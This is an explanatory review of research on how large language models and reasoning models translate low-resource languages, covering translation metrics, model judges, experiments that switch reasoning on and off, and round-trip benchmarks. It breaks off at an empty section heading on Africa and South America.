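# How Well Large Language Models Translate Low-Resource Languages

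## Low-resource languages, reasoning models and how translations are scored

People speak more than 7,000 languages. *Omnilingual MT* (Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that slightly under half of the world's population grew up with one of the 20 largest, and that about 88% speak one of the 200 largest as a first or second language. Translation programs learn from text, so they tend to do worst in languages with little text online.

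For years, machine translation relied on programs built only for that task. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next, now translate too, including into languages that nobody set out to teach them. Some of these are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. This has helped a great deal in mathematics, but it is much less clear that it helps with a sentence in Quechua or Tigrinya, where the problem may be that the words never appeared in the model's training data.

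### What makes a language low-resource

Researchers have no agreed definition of a low-resource language. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers on such languages and found the label applied for many reasons, including poverty, lack of official status, few linguists, missing software, too little data, and speakers having no say in what gets built. *In Data or Invisible* (2026) still found that the criteria "vary a lot". For translation, a useful narrower definition is a language with little digital text and, above all, few parallel sentences, which are sentences paired with their translations.

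Alastruey and colleagues at Meta classify languages by their number of parallel documents, most of which are single sentences. A language with more than 50 million is high-resource, one with 1 million to 50 million is mid-resource, one with 40,000 to 1 million is low-resource, one with 1,000 to 40,000 is extremely low-resource, and one with fewer than 1,000 is zero-resource. They set the thresholds at 1 million and 40,000 where the quality of their own system's translations visibly changed. Forty thousand documents is roughly a Bible plus one other source, and for many languages the Bible is most of what exists. Setiawan, Merx and Lau, in *Proceedings for the Ninth Workshop on Technologies for Machine Translation* (2026), worked on Dhao, an Indonesian language with no digital text beyond the New Testament. Their system's score fell by a quarter when they moved from the New Testament to the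 Old Testament.

The number of people who speak a language is a poor guide to how much of the web is written in it. Tagalog has about 80 million speakers but makes up only 0.010% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers use for training. Icelandic, with 370,000 speakers, has nearly four times that share. English makes up 41%, and Fijian and Dzongkha 0.0001% each. These figures come from *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark from the language-services company RWS. Across the languages tested, translation quality correlated closely (0.86) with the logarithm of this share, though the penalty for languages that are scarce on the web has been shrinking with successive models.

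Different spelling standards make the shortage of text worse. Between 40,000 and 60,000 people in Switzerland speak Romansh, and they write it in five regional standards plus a constructed one for official use. *Translation Asymmetry in LLMs as a Data Augmentation Factor* (Vamvas, Pérez Prat and colleagues, 2026) gives the sentence "I didn't say that" in all six, including *Quei hai jeu buca detg* in Sursilvan and *Que nu d'heja dit* in Puter. The small amount of Romansh text is therefore divided among six standards, and a good translation can look wrong when compared with a reference written in another standard.

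Someone who knows both languages then has to check the output. Alastruey and colleagues note that in many of these communities, the most fluent speakers are older people whose other language is the national one, while younger people know English but less of the heritage language. This makes it hard to find a qualified judge of English-to-Mískito translation. Even for Romansh, which is taught in schools in a rich country, Vamvas and colleagues recruited 17 raters, with only two each for three of the six varieties.

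Some low-resource languages appear a little in a model's training data, and others hardly at all. With a little exposure, the model learns some vocabulary and grammar, which a good prompt may draw out. For an almost unseen language, the model depends on what the prompt supplies or on the language's resemblance to others it has seen. In one well-known test, the prompt supplies a grammar book of Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea. Alastruey and colleagues found that some languages with under 1,000 parallel documents translated well, and they suspect this is because those languages have close relatives with plenty of text. Resemblance can also mislead a model. Khamis found that small models asked for Tatar often produced Turkish words. Developers seldom publish their training data, so whether a model has seen a language a little or hardly at all is usually a guess.

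### Why writing the language is harder than reading it

Kokborok, a language of northeast India, shows the usual pattern of higher scores for translation into English than out of it. The system in *Towards High-Quality Machine Translation for Kokborok* (2026) scored 38.56 into English and 15.25 out of it on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of word overlap. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because exact word matches are rarer in some languages than in others. But the paper's explanation for the gap is sensible: the underlying model already produced good English and had had little exposure to Kokborok.

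Someone who recognises two thirds of the words in a text can often guess the rest and put the guess into ordinary English. Translating into the low-resource language is harder because the translator has to produce every word, ending and spelling. Vamvas and colleagues list three possible causes, which they call speculative. Knowledge of related languages may help models understand a language more than it helps them write it. The target language may have several competing standards. Models also break text in rare languages into more pieces, which gives them more chances to make mistakes, and early mistakes lead to later ones.

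Researchers who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model, on Romansh think the language's competing standards matter most. When they asked for a translation into the Sutsilvan variety, the output scored 10.0 BLEU against the Sutsilvan reference and 27.2 against the reference in the official, constructed standard, which dominates Romansh on the web. The model wrote a form of Romansh, but not the one requested. Some later Gemini versions confuse the varieties less but still favour the better-documented ones.

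### How three kinds of system produce a translation

All three generate their output one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. They differ in their training data and in what they generate before the translation.

A dedicated translation system is built or fine-tuned only to translate. Google Translate is the most familiar example, but researchers most often adapt NLLB, which Meta released in 2022 for about 200 languages. NLLB's encoder converts each token of the source sentence into a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. Its decoder then generates the translation one token at a time, using those numbers and the tokens it has already generated. Training on parallel sentences adjusts the system's weights to make the human translation of each source sentence more probable. A tag specifies the output language. NLLB had no tag for Romansh, so Vamvas and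 colleagues added six, one for each variety, and trained the system further.

A general language model usually has only a decoder, and most of its training text is not parallel. It translates because the prompt contains a source sentence and an instruction, and a translation is the likely continuation. This makes it flexible, because a user can add a dictionary, a style or a few sample translations, and the model can use them without any change to its weights, which is known as in-context learning. It also makes the model more likely to depart from the requested task when the prompt changes. When Vamvas and colleagues removed the sample translations from their prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash translated Romansh into English instead of the German they had asked for.

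Dedicated translation systems differ from general language models more in purpose than in architecture. Meta, for example, built one of its dedicated Omnilingual systems by further training Llama 3, a general model, for translation.

A reasoning model is a language model trained further to write out its intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. Developers commonly do this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. In *Reasoning over Grammar*, Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a version of this method on two very small languages, with four or eight attempts per sentence. The final translation counted for 75% of the score, the intermediate phrases for 15%, and keeping to the required format for 10%.

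The trace works because it becomes part of the text that the model continues from. The final translation can build on the trace's analysis of a verb ending, for example, whether that analysis is right or wrong. The trace cannot supply a word that is in neither the weights nor the prompt. It is also not necessarily written in the low-resource language. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) found that models answering mathematics and general-knowledge questions in other languages nearly always reasoned in English. Researchers can turn the trace off in many reasoning models to compare the same model with and without it.

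### Four abilities, followed through one sentence

Claims that a model "knows" a language run together at least four things: knowing a word, analysing a form, understanding a sentence, and writing an accurate and natural translation. Pei and colleagues published an example that pulls them apart. It is in Xibe, which has around 30,000 native speakers in northwest China:

*xan be gidame honggon hvlhambi*

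A dictionary gives the possible meanings of each word but doesn't show which one is intended. *Xan* is "ear", *honggon* is "small bell", and *hvlhambi* is "rob" or "steal". *Gidame* comes from a verb whose senses include "press", "crush", "close" and "shut". *Be* marks the object of a verb and has no English equivalent.

The ending *-me* marks an action that happens at the same time as the main one, and *-mbi* marks a present, future or habitual action. So there is a main act of stealing and another act that accompanies it.

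Understanding the sentence then requires working out how its words relate. *Be* marks the ears as the object of *gidame*, so the ears are being closed. The bell has no marker, but Xibe can drop the marker when an inanimate object is right next to its verb, so the bell is the thing being stolen. The sentence therefore describes somebody stealing a bell with their ears shut.

The reference translation is "Cover ears while stealing a bell". In English, the translator has to use "cover" rather than "close" for the ears. The Xibe sentence also names no subject, so the translator has to pick one or word the sentence without one. The sentence closely matches a Chinese proverb about a thief who covers his own ears so that nobody will hear the bell. *Deceiving Yourself 掩耳盗铃*, an entry in USC's folklore archive, records that people use it to describe those who fool themselves. Pei and colleagues do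 not mention the proverb, but if it is the source, readers who have never heard it will understand the words of the translation but not its point.

One of their fine-tuned models produced "He is robbing small bells at the ear." Its trace shows that it had most of the words right, including "ear" and "small bell", but still got the sentence wrong. It correctly labelled *be* as an object marker and reproduced the grammar rule, then glossed the phrase as "at the ear" anyway. It took *gidame* as "pressing" and attached it to the stealing without its object. Because the English was grammatical, a reader who knows no Xibe would have little to go on except the odd meaning.

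Burkert and colleagues also found a gap between translation and grammatical judgment in a larger test, which asked models whether single sentences in 30 languages contained a grammatical error. The best model scored 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and models that translated competently were often close to chance. Linguists had written the sentences to fool models and kept only those that fooled at least two out of five, so the result exaggerates how bad models are at ordinary grammar. It still shows that a model can translate competently with a weak grasp of grammar.

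### Scores that compare an output with a reference

The oldest scores in common use need a reference translation, a human version to compare with. BLEU counts how many of the output's single words, and runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. If *p*₁ to *p*₄ are those four proportions, then

BLEU = 100 × *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *B* is 1 for an output at least as long as the reference and smaller for a shorter one. A single sentence often has no matching run of four words, which makes the product zero, so researchers normally pool the counts over a whole test set.

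BLEU scores a translation by the words and word sequences it shares with a reference, so it can rate nonsense above a fair translation. For the Xibe reference "Cover ears while stealing a bell", the nonsensical "Cover a bell while stealing ears" matches on all six words and two of its five word pairs. "He blocks his ears to steal the bell" is a fair translation, but it matches on only two of its eight words and no pairs.

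chrF++ works mostly on runs of one to six characters, plus single words and word pairs. It combines precision *P* (how much of the output is in the reference) with recall *R* (how much of the reference is in the output), weighted towards recall:

chrF++ = 100 × 5*PR* / (4*P* + *R*)

Character-level scoring gives partial credit for a right stem with a wrong ending. This suits languages such as Quechua, which build long words out of many parts, so Dhawan and colleagues, in the LoResMT workshop volume, preferred it to BLEU. But it still compares only strings, not meaning, so "Robbing small bells at the ear" gets credit for "bell" and "ear".

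COMET is a neural network trained to predict the rating a human would give, so it can recognise a paraphrase. XCOMET, a later version, also marks likely errors. Burkert and colleagues say that COMET needs a reference translation, while Alastruey and colleagues call it reference-free; the COMET family includes both kinds. All of them need human ratings to learn from and an underlying model already trained on the language. Vamvas and colleagues used BLEU for output in Romansh because no trained score existed for that language. Their results also show that a COMET-type score can stay high when the output is in the wrong language. When Gemini answered in English instead of German, BLEU fell from 51.2 to 3.2, but the COMET-type score fell only from 91.0 to 85.2.

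### Scores that count errors

Multidimensional Quality Metrics, or MQM, starts from the errors themselves. A qualified assessor marks each faulty stretch of text, names the type of error and grades its severity. No reference is necessary, but the assessor must know both languages well. Skorobogat and colleagues use these penalties:

- 1 point for a minor error, such as slight awkwardness that does not affect comprehension
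- 5 for a major error, which alters the meaning
- 25 for a critical error: complete loss of meaning, invented content or a danger to safety

The score is 100 minus the total, and a translation passes if it scores 80 or more. The pass rate is the share of translations that pass.

| Errors marked | Penalty | Score | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minor | 20 | 80 | Pass |
| 4 major | 20 | 80 | Pass |
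| 4 major, 1 minor | 21 | 79 | Fail |
| 1 critical | 25 | 75 | Fail |

An assessor who judged that the bells "at the ear" had lost the meaning completely would give 75, and that error alone would make the sentence fail. A text with four altered meanings still passes, which might be tolerable in a hotel review but not in a dosage leaflet.

The simple sum also ignores length, so longer passages are more likely to fail. *LQM* (2026) keeps the penalties of 1, 5 and 25 but divides the total by the number of words. Four major errors then give a score of 60 in a 50-word text and 92 in a 250-word one. One critical error in the 250-word text gives 90, which still passes if the pass mark is 80. *Are Large Language Models State-of-the-art Quality Estimators for Machine Translation* (2024) deducts 10 for a critical error, so a text starting from 100 could contain two and still reach 80. *The Devil is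 in the Errors* (2023) reports the penalty itself, from 0 for a perfect segment to 25 for the worst, so a lower number is better.

Researchers also choose the pass mark. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026), on translating the ancient Greek physician Galen, fails any text that scores below 87 or contains a critical error. Six translations scored 87 to 94 but failed because of the critical-error rule. An MQM score is hard to interpret without knowing the penalties, how text length was treated and the pass mark.

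Error Span Annotation (ESA) is similar to MQM but quicker. The assessor highlights errors and grades their severity, without sorting them into types, and then gives the whole text a score from 0 to 100. The assessor chooses this score rather than calculating it from the marked errors, so one disastrous error can weigh as heavily as the assessor thinks it should. However, two people can mark the same errors and give different scores. Like MQM, ESA needs competent bilinguals.

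### Language models as judges

Where such people are scarce, researchers often use a model judge, a language model that grades translations. The judge can follow the same procedure as human graders. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Translation Evaluators?* (2025) describes judges that receive the MQM guidelines and either mark errors, from which a program computes a score, or give a score directly. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) has a model grade each error from 1 to 4, using severity criteria from the human guidelines of WMT, the field's annual competition. The score is the negative of the sum of these grades, so errors graded 2, 1 and 3 give −6, which can't be compared directly with an MQM score of 94.

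A judge that reads the translation itself needs to know the language at least as well as the model that wrote it. Burkert and colleagues point out that judges are least reliable in low-resource languages and also tend to favour their own output. Two other studies kept the comparison in English. Pei and colleagues translated only into English and had the judge, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, rate each output from 0 to 100 against a human reference. Skorobogat and colleagues used round-trip translation, which takes an English text into another language and back, so their judge, Grok 4.1 Fast, compared two English texts and needed no reference. However, a judge that doesn't read the sentence in the low-resource language can miss awkward phrasing or the wrong level of politeness, because these errors can disappear when the text is translated back into English.

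## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off

Researchers often switch reasoning off in an open model by placing an empty reasoning trace after the instruction, so that the model goes straight to its translation. The weights and source text stay the same, so a difference in quality should come from the trace. Comparing a reasoning model with a different model gives weaker evidence, because the two also differ in size, age and training data.

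### Nine languages with plenty of text

*Unlocking Reasoning Capability on Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (Rajaee, Vincent and colleagues, February 2026) reports a paired test of four models from 2025, with reasoning on and off. Most of the researchers work at Cohere, which makes one of the models, Command-A-Reasoning. The models translated English into Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Korean and Russian. The texts came from WMT24++, a benchmark that extends the 2024 WMT competition to 55 languages and dialects. The researchers scored the output with XCOMET-XL, a version of XCOMET, where 100 is the best possible score.

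| Model | With reasoning | Without reasoning | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command-A-Reasoning | 77.3 | 78.3 | −1.0 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 80.1 | 80.4 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.9 | 78.7 | −3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.6 | 79.9 | −1.3 |

All four models did worse on average with reasoning on. Reasoning raised the score in only one of the 36 combinations of model and language. Claude 4 Opus, translating into Farsi, scored 81.5 with reasoning on and 81.0 with it off.

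The losses vary a lot in size. Rajaee and colleagues treat half a point of XCOMET-XL as about as noticeable to people as one point of BLEU, and Claude's average loss is less than half a point. DeepSeek-R1's loss is large, but about two thirds of it comes from Chinese, Korean and Japanese, where its score fell by 8.9, 7.6 and 6.5 points. In French and Russian it fell by less than a point. So something seems to go wrong with this model's reasoning traces in East Asian languages in particular. Nobody checked the translations by hand, and XCOMET has weaknesses.

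All nine target languages have large amounts of digital text, so none is low-resource. A model trained on a lot of French can usually produce a good French sentence at the first attempt, which leaves little for a reasoning trace to improve. The effect could be different for a language that the model has only partly learned. Reasoning through a sentence might help the model find a word it would otherwise have missed, or it might give the model more chances to make a mistake.

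### Four languages with less text

In *LLM Reasoning for Machine Translation*, Zebaze, Bawden and Sagot (2025) compared translations with and without reasoning from Qwen3, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models ranged from 0.6 billion to 32 billion parameters. In ten mostly European languages, the scores were close but slightly better without reasoning. They then had the models translate English texts about COVID-19 into ten other languages. They class three of these, Khmer, Marathi and Nepali, as low-resource, and Burkert and colleagues put a fourth, Tagalog, in their lowest-resource group. Each cell below gives the BLEU score with reasoning, then without.

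| Model | Khmer | Marathi | Nepali | Tagalog |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B | 9.2 / 8.3 | 7.8 / 7.8 | 9.8 / 8.1 | 21.6 / 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.7 / 16.2 | 12.0 / 11.9 | 15.3 / 14.4 | 27.4 / 30.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.1 / 22.3 | 15.1 / 15.1 | 18.2 / 17.9 | 32.4 / 34.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16.5 / 21.2 | 13.3 / 16.6 | 17.4 / 20.8 | 31.4 / 36.1 |

In Nepali, reasoning helped the three smaller models a little, and the benefit shrank as the models got larger. In Tagalog, every model lost about two points or more with reasoning on. The Nepali results would fit the idea that reasoning is most useful to models that are weak in the language, but the Tagalog results don't.

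With reasoning on, Qwen3-32B, the largest model, unexpectedly scored below Qwen3-14B in all four languages. In a separate test with five sample translations in the prompt, reasoning cut its Czech score from 34.3 to 15.7. A drop that large looks more like the result of failed outputs than of slightly worse translations. One possible cause is the 3,500-token limit on the reasoning trace, since a model that reaches such a limit before answering may produce no usable translation. *PluraMath* (2026), which tested open models of widely different sizes on translation as a side experiment, dealt with this by inserting a sentence that ends the trace and prompts the model to answer. Without a step like that, an on/off test partly measures how often a model reaches the limit before answering.

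Zebaze and colleagues did find one clear benefit of reasoning. Models with fewer than about 8 billion parameters often answered in English or Chinese when they struggled with the target language, and reasoning helped them keep to the right one. This benefit did not show in the neural scores. For Qwen3-0.6B translating into Czech, the XCOMET score was 16.5 with reasoning and 55.2 without, because XCOMET rated fluent text in the wrong language above poor Czech. BLEU was slightly higher with reasoning (4.6 against 4.0). Larger models seldom answered in the wrong language in the languages tested, and reasoning did not improve their translations.

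### Traces that run straight through the text

Rajaee and colleagues examined the models' reasoning traces to see why reasoning helps so much in mathematics but so little in translation. A model working on a hard mathematical problem often tries an approach, finds that it fails and goes back. When translating, the models mostly divided the text into segments and translated each in turn, rarely comparing alternatives or returning to an earlier choice.

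In one published example, DeepSeek-R1 translated two sentences about deadlines in the US Congress into French. It worked phrase by phrase, using *le républicain de Louisiane* for "Louisiana Republican" and *19 janvier* for the date, and never wrote a full draft that it could then criticise. Its reasoning included a note that "continuing resolution", an American budget term, needed a French explanation in parentheses, but the final translation has only the English term and its abbreviation.

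Rajaee and colleagues measured this by counting the words "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often mark a change of direction. Command-A-Reasoning averaged 1.56 such changes per trace, DeepSeek-R1 0.107, Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.012 and Claude 4 Opus 0.006. The measure is crude because a model can weigh two phrasings without using either word. The counts also don't explain which models lost most. Claude had the fewest changes and the smallest loss, while Command-A had by far the most and still lost a full point. The rarity of these changes in most models may explain why reasoning doesn't help much, but not why it does harm.

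Another possibility is that the traces are not good enough, and that a weaker model would translate better with a stronger model's trace. The team tested this by inserting traces from all four models into Command-A-Reasoning and DeepSeek-R1, which then wrote the final translations. Traces from Claude 4 Opus, the best translator of the four, improved DeepSeek-R1's output but not Command-A-Reasoning's. Neither model did notably worse with another model's trace than with its own.

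### Training a model to draft and revise

Rajaee and colleagues concluded that translation needs a different kind of trace, and they trained a model to produce one. They began with documents in 23 languages and had Command-A-Translate, Cohere's translation model, translate each of them four times:

1. It wrote a rough draft.
2. It revised the draft for accuracy.
3. It revised the result for fluency.
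4. It compared the three versions and wrote a final translation.

This gave 320,000 usable documents, but the final version was substantially better than the draft in fewer than 10% of them. The team measured this with MetricX, a neural score from 0 to 25 where lower is better. They kept the 28,000 documents that improved by at least half a point, which they equate with half a minor error on the MQM scale. Each training trace contained the whole first draft, followed by revisions of only the difficult sentences. They then trained Command-A-Reasoning on the source texts, these traces and the final translations.

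For comparison, they trained the same model on the same final translations without any real reasoning trace, and again with ordinary traces written by Command-A-Reasoning or DeepSeek-R1.

| Training given to Command-A-Reasoning | Average XCOMET-XL |
| --- | --- |
| None | 77.3 |
| Final translations only | 81.5 |
| Final translations with ordinary traces | 81.6 |
| Final translations with draft-and-revise traces | 82.0 |

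The full method raised the score by 4.7 points, of which 4.2 came from training on good translations and 0.5 from the drafting and revising steps. Those steps added 1.1 points in Arabic and 0.9 in Farsi, but no more than 0.2 in Hindi, Japanese, Korean or Chinese. The method also needed a fair amount of data. With 1,000 examples instead of 28,000, the model reached only 78.2.

A further experiment separated the quality of the traces from the quality of the translations. When the team replaced the final translations with Command-A-Reasoning's own weaker ones, the model scored 78.1 with ordinary traces and 79.1 with draft-and-revise traces. With translations by DeepSeek-R1, the scores were 77.1 and 78.7. The new traces helped more when the translations were poor. But the draft-and-revise traces still contained drafts by the stronger Command-A-Translate, so the model may have learned from those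 good translations rather than from the revisions.

### Whether the steps or the drafts do the work

Zebaze and colleagues had already tested that possibility in English-to-Xhosa translation. Xhosa, a language of southern Africa, has much less digital text than any of the nine languages in the Cohere study. The researchers used a larger model, Llama 4 Scout, to write training traces for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3.

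In the first set of traces, the larger model explained how to get from the English sentence to the Xhosa one. It followed six templates based on steps human translators take, such as finding the subject and verb or translating the result back to check it. The small model scored about half a BLEU point lower when trained on translations with these explanations than when trained on the translations alone.

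Other traces contained attempts at the translation, and these helped by up to 3.5 BLEU points. To find the cause, the researchers used an automatic quality score to choose the better of the original translation and the best draft in the trace, then trained on that translation without the trace. For the four methods that drafted whole sentences, this worked better than training with the trace. Choosing the best translation across all the methods raised the small model from about 14 BLEU to 18, with no reasoning and no extra sentences. When the larger model's drafts were no better than the original translations, the traces did not help.

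Unlike the others, one method helped even though its traces contained no better translation of the whole sentence. It split each sentence into short phrases and put their translations in the trace, where they may have worked like a small phrasebook for that sentence.

Rajaee and colleagues write that their results do not support Zebaze and colleagues' earlier conclusion about training on traces, but the two studies share several findings. Both found that ordinary explanatory traces add almost nothing to plain training, that traces with drafts can help, and that the quality of the final translation matters more. They disagree about whether drafting and revising still helps once the model is learning from the best available translation. Rajaee and colleagues measured a gain of half a point, while Zebaze and colleagues found that the extra steps generally added nothing.

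The difference could come from the models. Command-A-Reasoning has 111 billion parameters and could already reason, whereas the small Gemma model had to learn both the reasoning steps and a good deal of Xhosa. The Xhosa result is more relevant to building a system for a low-resource language, and it supports spending money on more and better translations. Reinforcement learning did not change this conclusion, since it added about 1.3 BLEU points in Xhosa, compared with about 6 from further plain training on the same new parallel sentences.

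### Comparing reasoning models with other models

An earlier study, *Evaluating o1-Like LLMs* (Chen, Song and colleagues, February 2025), found results more favourable to reasoning, but it compared different models. It tested six reasoning models, including OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1, against three others. In English-to-German translation, o1 scored 43.9 BLEU and GPT-4o scored 21.7.

That gap is poor evidence that reasoning helps, because GPT-4o's score is suspiciously low. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 36.3 on the same sentences. GPT-4o slightly outscored o1 in the opposite direction, from German to English. The prompt also did not tell the models to return only the translation, so extra commentary may have lowered some scores.

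The study is also inconsistent about ambiguous sentences without context. Its abstract reports that DeepSeek-R1 beat GPT-4o on them, but its main text reports that models without reasoning did better. The scores could support either claim, since DeepSeek-R1 scored higher on COMET (82.0 against 81.3) but lower on BLEU (25.0 against 29.2).

The measurements of output length and speed are more useful. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 578 tokens and 42 seconds per sentence, while DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same company that does not reason first, averaged 14 tokens and 1.6 seconds. Hardware and software have changed since then, but a model still has to generate its entire reasoning trace before the reader sees a translation.

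Chen and colleagues also describe a failure they call rambling. They gave QwQ, an open reasoning model, a short Chinese sentence about a great scientist. It produced guesses about who the scientist might be, followed by a "final translation" that was a paragraph about the purpose of science. In a sample of 100 outputs per model, the reasoning models broke the instructions in roughly 3% to 10% of cases. *PluraMath* found that Olmo, a more recent open model, also kept adding information to its translations, which led to long answers and low scores. Someone who can't read the target language may pass on such a translation without noticing the problem.

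### Refusals in four Uralic languages

*Evaluating OpenAI GPT Models for Translation of Endangered Uralic Languages* (Tereshchenko, Hämäläinen and Myroniuk, 2025) covers languages that are much scarcer online. It tested five OpenAI models on translation from Finnish into Komi-Zyrian, Moksha, Erzya and Udmurt, related languages spoken in Russia. Two of the models, o3 and o4-mini, reason before answering, while GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini do not. The main finding was that the reasoning models refused 16 percentage points less often, and the paper concludes that they are more suitable for languages with complex word forms.

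The evidence can't support that conclusion, because the study measured refusals rather than accuracy and used only five sentences per language. A model can be good at deciding whether to attempt a translation but bad at translating Moksha, or the reverse. Suppose a model can translate only five out of 20 sentences correctly. If it recognises this and declines the other 15, its refusal rate is 75% and all its translations are right. If it attempts all 20, its refusal rate is zero and three quarters of its translations are wrong. The model that refuses is much safer for someone who can't read Moksha. Developers can also train a model to refuse more or less often without teaching it any more of the language.

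Some of the paper's examples show that an attempted translation may be of little use. GPT-4o's answer to one Udmurt request broke down into repetition, which the researchers marked as incorrect, but it was not a refusal. o4-mini returned nothing for the same sentence, yet the paper lists its refusal rate in Udmurt as zero. When o3 translated a Finnish phrase meaning "Finland's land and nature" into Komi-Zyrian, it used *priroda*, the Russian word for nature, where the reference translation has the Komi word *vör-va*. The researchers accepted this as a close paraphrase. It may be one, since languages in Russia borrow many Russian words, but only a test of accuracy with Komi readers could confirm that.

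Other outputs are better. In Erzya, o3's translation of a sentence about the Kalevala, Finland's national epic, matched the reference word for word. The published translation may have been in o3's training data, since two good translators seldom choose the same words for a whole sentence, but the match could also reflect skill.

The refusal rates themselves are unreliable, because the paper's tables disagree:

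| Model | Refusals by language | Refusals overall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0% to 20% | 45% |
| o3 | 25% to 50% | 50% |
| o4-mini | 0% to 33% | 8% |

GPT-4's overall refusal rate of 45% is higher than its rate in any single language, which is impossible for an average if the figures by language are right. An overall rate of 50% for o3 would require it to have refused half the time in every language, but it did so only in Moksha. Some of the individual percentages, such as 36.4%, are also impossible with five sentences.

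The 16-point advantage is based on the overall rates. Averaging the rates by language instead gives a gap of about 13 points. It also puts GPT-4, an old model without reasoning, at 10%, so it attempted translations about as often as o4-mini, the best reasoning model. The test included too few sentences for either calculation to show which model a user should choose.

### Newer tests that favour reasoning

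In several tests from 2026, reasoning improved translation. Burkert and colleagues ran the broadest test, on models released up to June 2026. Reasoning raised the round-trip translation score in all 27 of their comparisons. Ten of the 29 target languages were low-resource, including Dzongkha, Fijian, Guarani and Tigrinya.

The average gain was small, at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 0.2 points on the five-point scale that the model judges used. The same team treated differences of up to 0.05 as equivalent when it tested whether temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, affected the results. Still, all 27 results were gains, which is hard to explain by chance. The setup may also have understated the benefit, because some models don't allow the lowest temperature when reasoning is on, and two of the five models in the temperature test translated slightly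 worse at their default setting. The average covers all 29 languages, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from the ten with the least text.

Several things could explain why this result differs from the Cohere study's. The models are newer and the languages more varied. Burkert and colleagues also scored round-trip translations, so reasoning may have helped mainly in translating back into English, when the model was reading the foreign language instead of writing it. Their judges scored only whether the meaning survived, not style. A translation that reasoning made more accurate but a little stiffer would do well in their test but could do worse under XCOMET.

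Two other studies suggest that none of these explanations is complete. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) scored translations from English directly, without translating them back. Reasoning improved the MetricX score by 0.26 points for Gemma 4 31B and by 0.39 for Qwen3-32B. But Zebaze and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B did slightly worse on MetricX with reasoning in most of the languages they tested. So reasoning can help or hurt the same model, depending on the texts, languages and settings. Both improvements are also small, equivalent to less than half a minor error per passage.

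*The Price of Reasoning* (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to translate, some with a reasoning trace and some with an empty one, and then tested each model with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on during translation improved quality for both groups. Models trained with an empty trace could still reason afterwards, so a developer could save time by training without reasoning and turn it on later for difficult texts.

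Whether reasoning helps with low-resource languages still depends on the model. In round-trip tests by Skorobogat and colleagues on chains of low-resource languages, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp passed only 7.2% of texts with reasoning and 1.0% without it, while Gemma 4 31B did as well or better without reasoning.

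## Round-trip tests across eight chains of languages

The DeepSeek and Gemma results come from Lost in Translation, a benchmark that Skorobogat and colleagues at the University of Tübingen released in April 2026. In each round trip, a model translates an English text through a chain of other languages and back into English, and a judge compares the result with the original. Researchers have checked translations this way since at least 1970. The method suits low-resource languages because it doesn't require a reference translation or anyone who can read Quechua or Hausa.

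The team built the benchmark because they doubted that existing multilingual tests measure language ability. Many of those tests consist of mathematics problems or general-knowledge questions in various languages. On one of them, MT-AIME24, six model variants ranked much as they did on a similar contest in English. When the researchers sorted one Qwen model's mistakes by hand, every mistake in French, Russian and Thai came from faulty reasoning rather than misreading the question. A developer could therefore raise such a score by making a model better at mathematics.

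### Five translations for each text

The benchmark has 200 English texts. Forty are academic abstracts, half from the humanities and half from science and engineering. Another 120 are passages that depend on logic, implication, politeness or the links between sentences. The last 40 are informal texts with slang and idioms.

Each text goes through four languages before it returns to English, so the model translates it five times. The model is prompted to use natural, idiomatic language and to add or leave out nothing. Grok 4.1 Fast then compares the two English texts and scores the result on the MQM scale, where 80 is a pass.

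The researchers tested 22 configurations, counting the same model with and without reasoning as two. For each chain, the table shows the percentage of texts that passed with Gemini 3 Flash, the overall leader, and with the best of the other 21 configurations.

| Chain | Languages, in order | Gemini 3 Flash | Best other |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| East Asia | Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Russian | 95.0 | 93.5 |
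| Central Europe | Romanian, Hungarian, German, Polish | 98.0 | 93.5 |
| Near East | Bulgarian, Greek, Turkish, Persian | 98.0 | 86.0 |
| Southeast Asia | Chinese, Thai, Vietnamese, Tagalog | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| South Asia | Hindi, Tamil, Bengali, Punjabi | 95.5 | 90.0 |
| North Europe | Icelandic, Swedish, Finnish, Lithuanian | 95.5 | 87.0 |
| Africa | Swahili, Arabic, Hausa, Amharic | 78.5 | 60.0 |
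| South America | Portuguese, Quechua, Spanish, Guarani | 40.0 | 15.0 |

Skorobogat and colleagues classify the first three chains as high-resource, the next three as medium-resource and the last two as low-resource. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97.0% on the high-resource chains, 94.7% on the medium-resource and 59.2% on the low-resource. The next best low-resource average was 32.0%, from Gemma 4 31B without reasoning.

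Thirteen of the 22 configurations passed fewer than 3% of texts in the low-resource chains, including some that did well elsewhere. For example, GLM-5 without reasoning passed 81.0% in the high-resource chains but only 1.0% in the low-resource ones. Qwen3-235B without reasoning passed 0.2% in the low-resource chains, which is less surprising because its developer doesn't list Quechua or Amharic among the languages it supports.

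### Africa and South America

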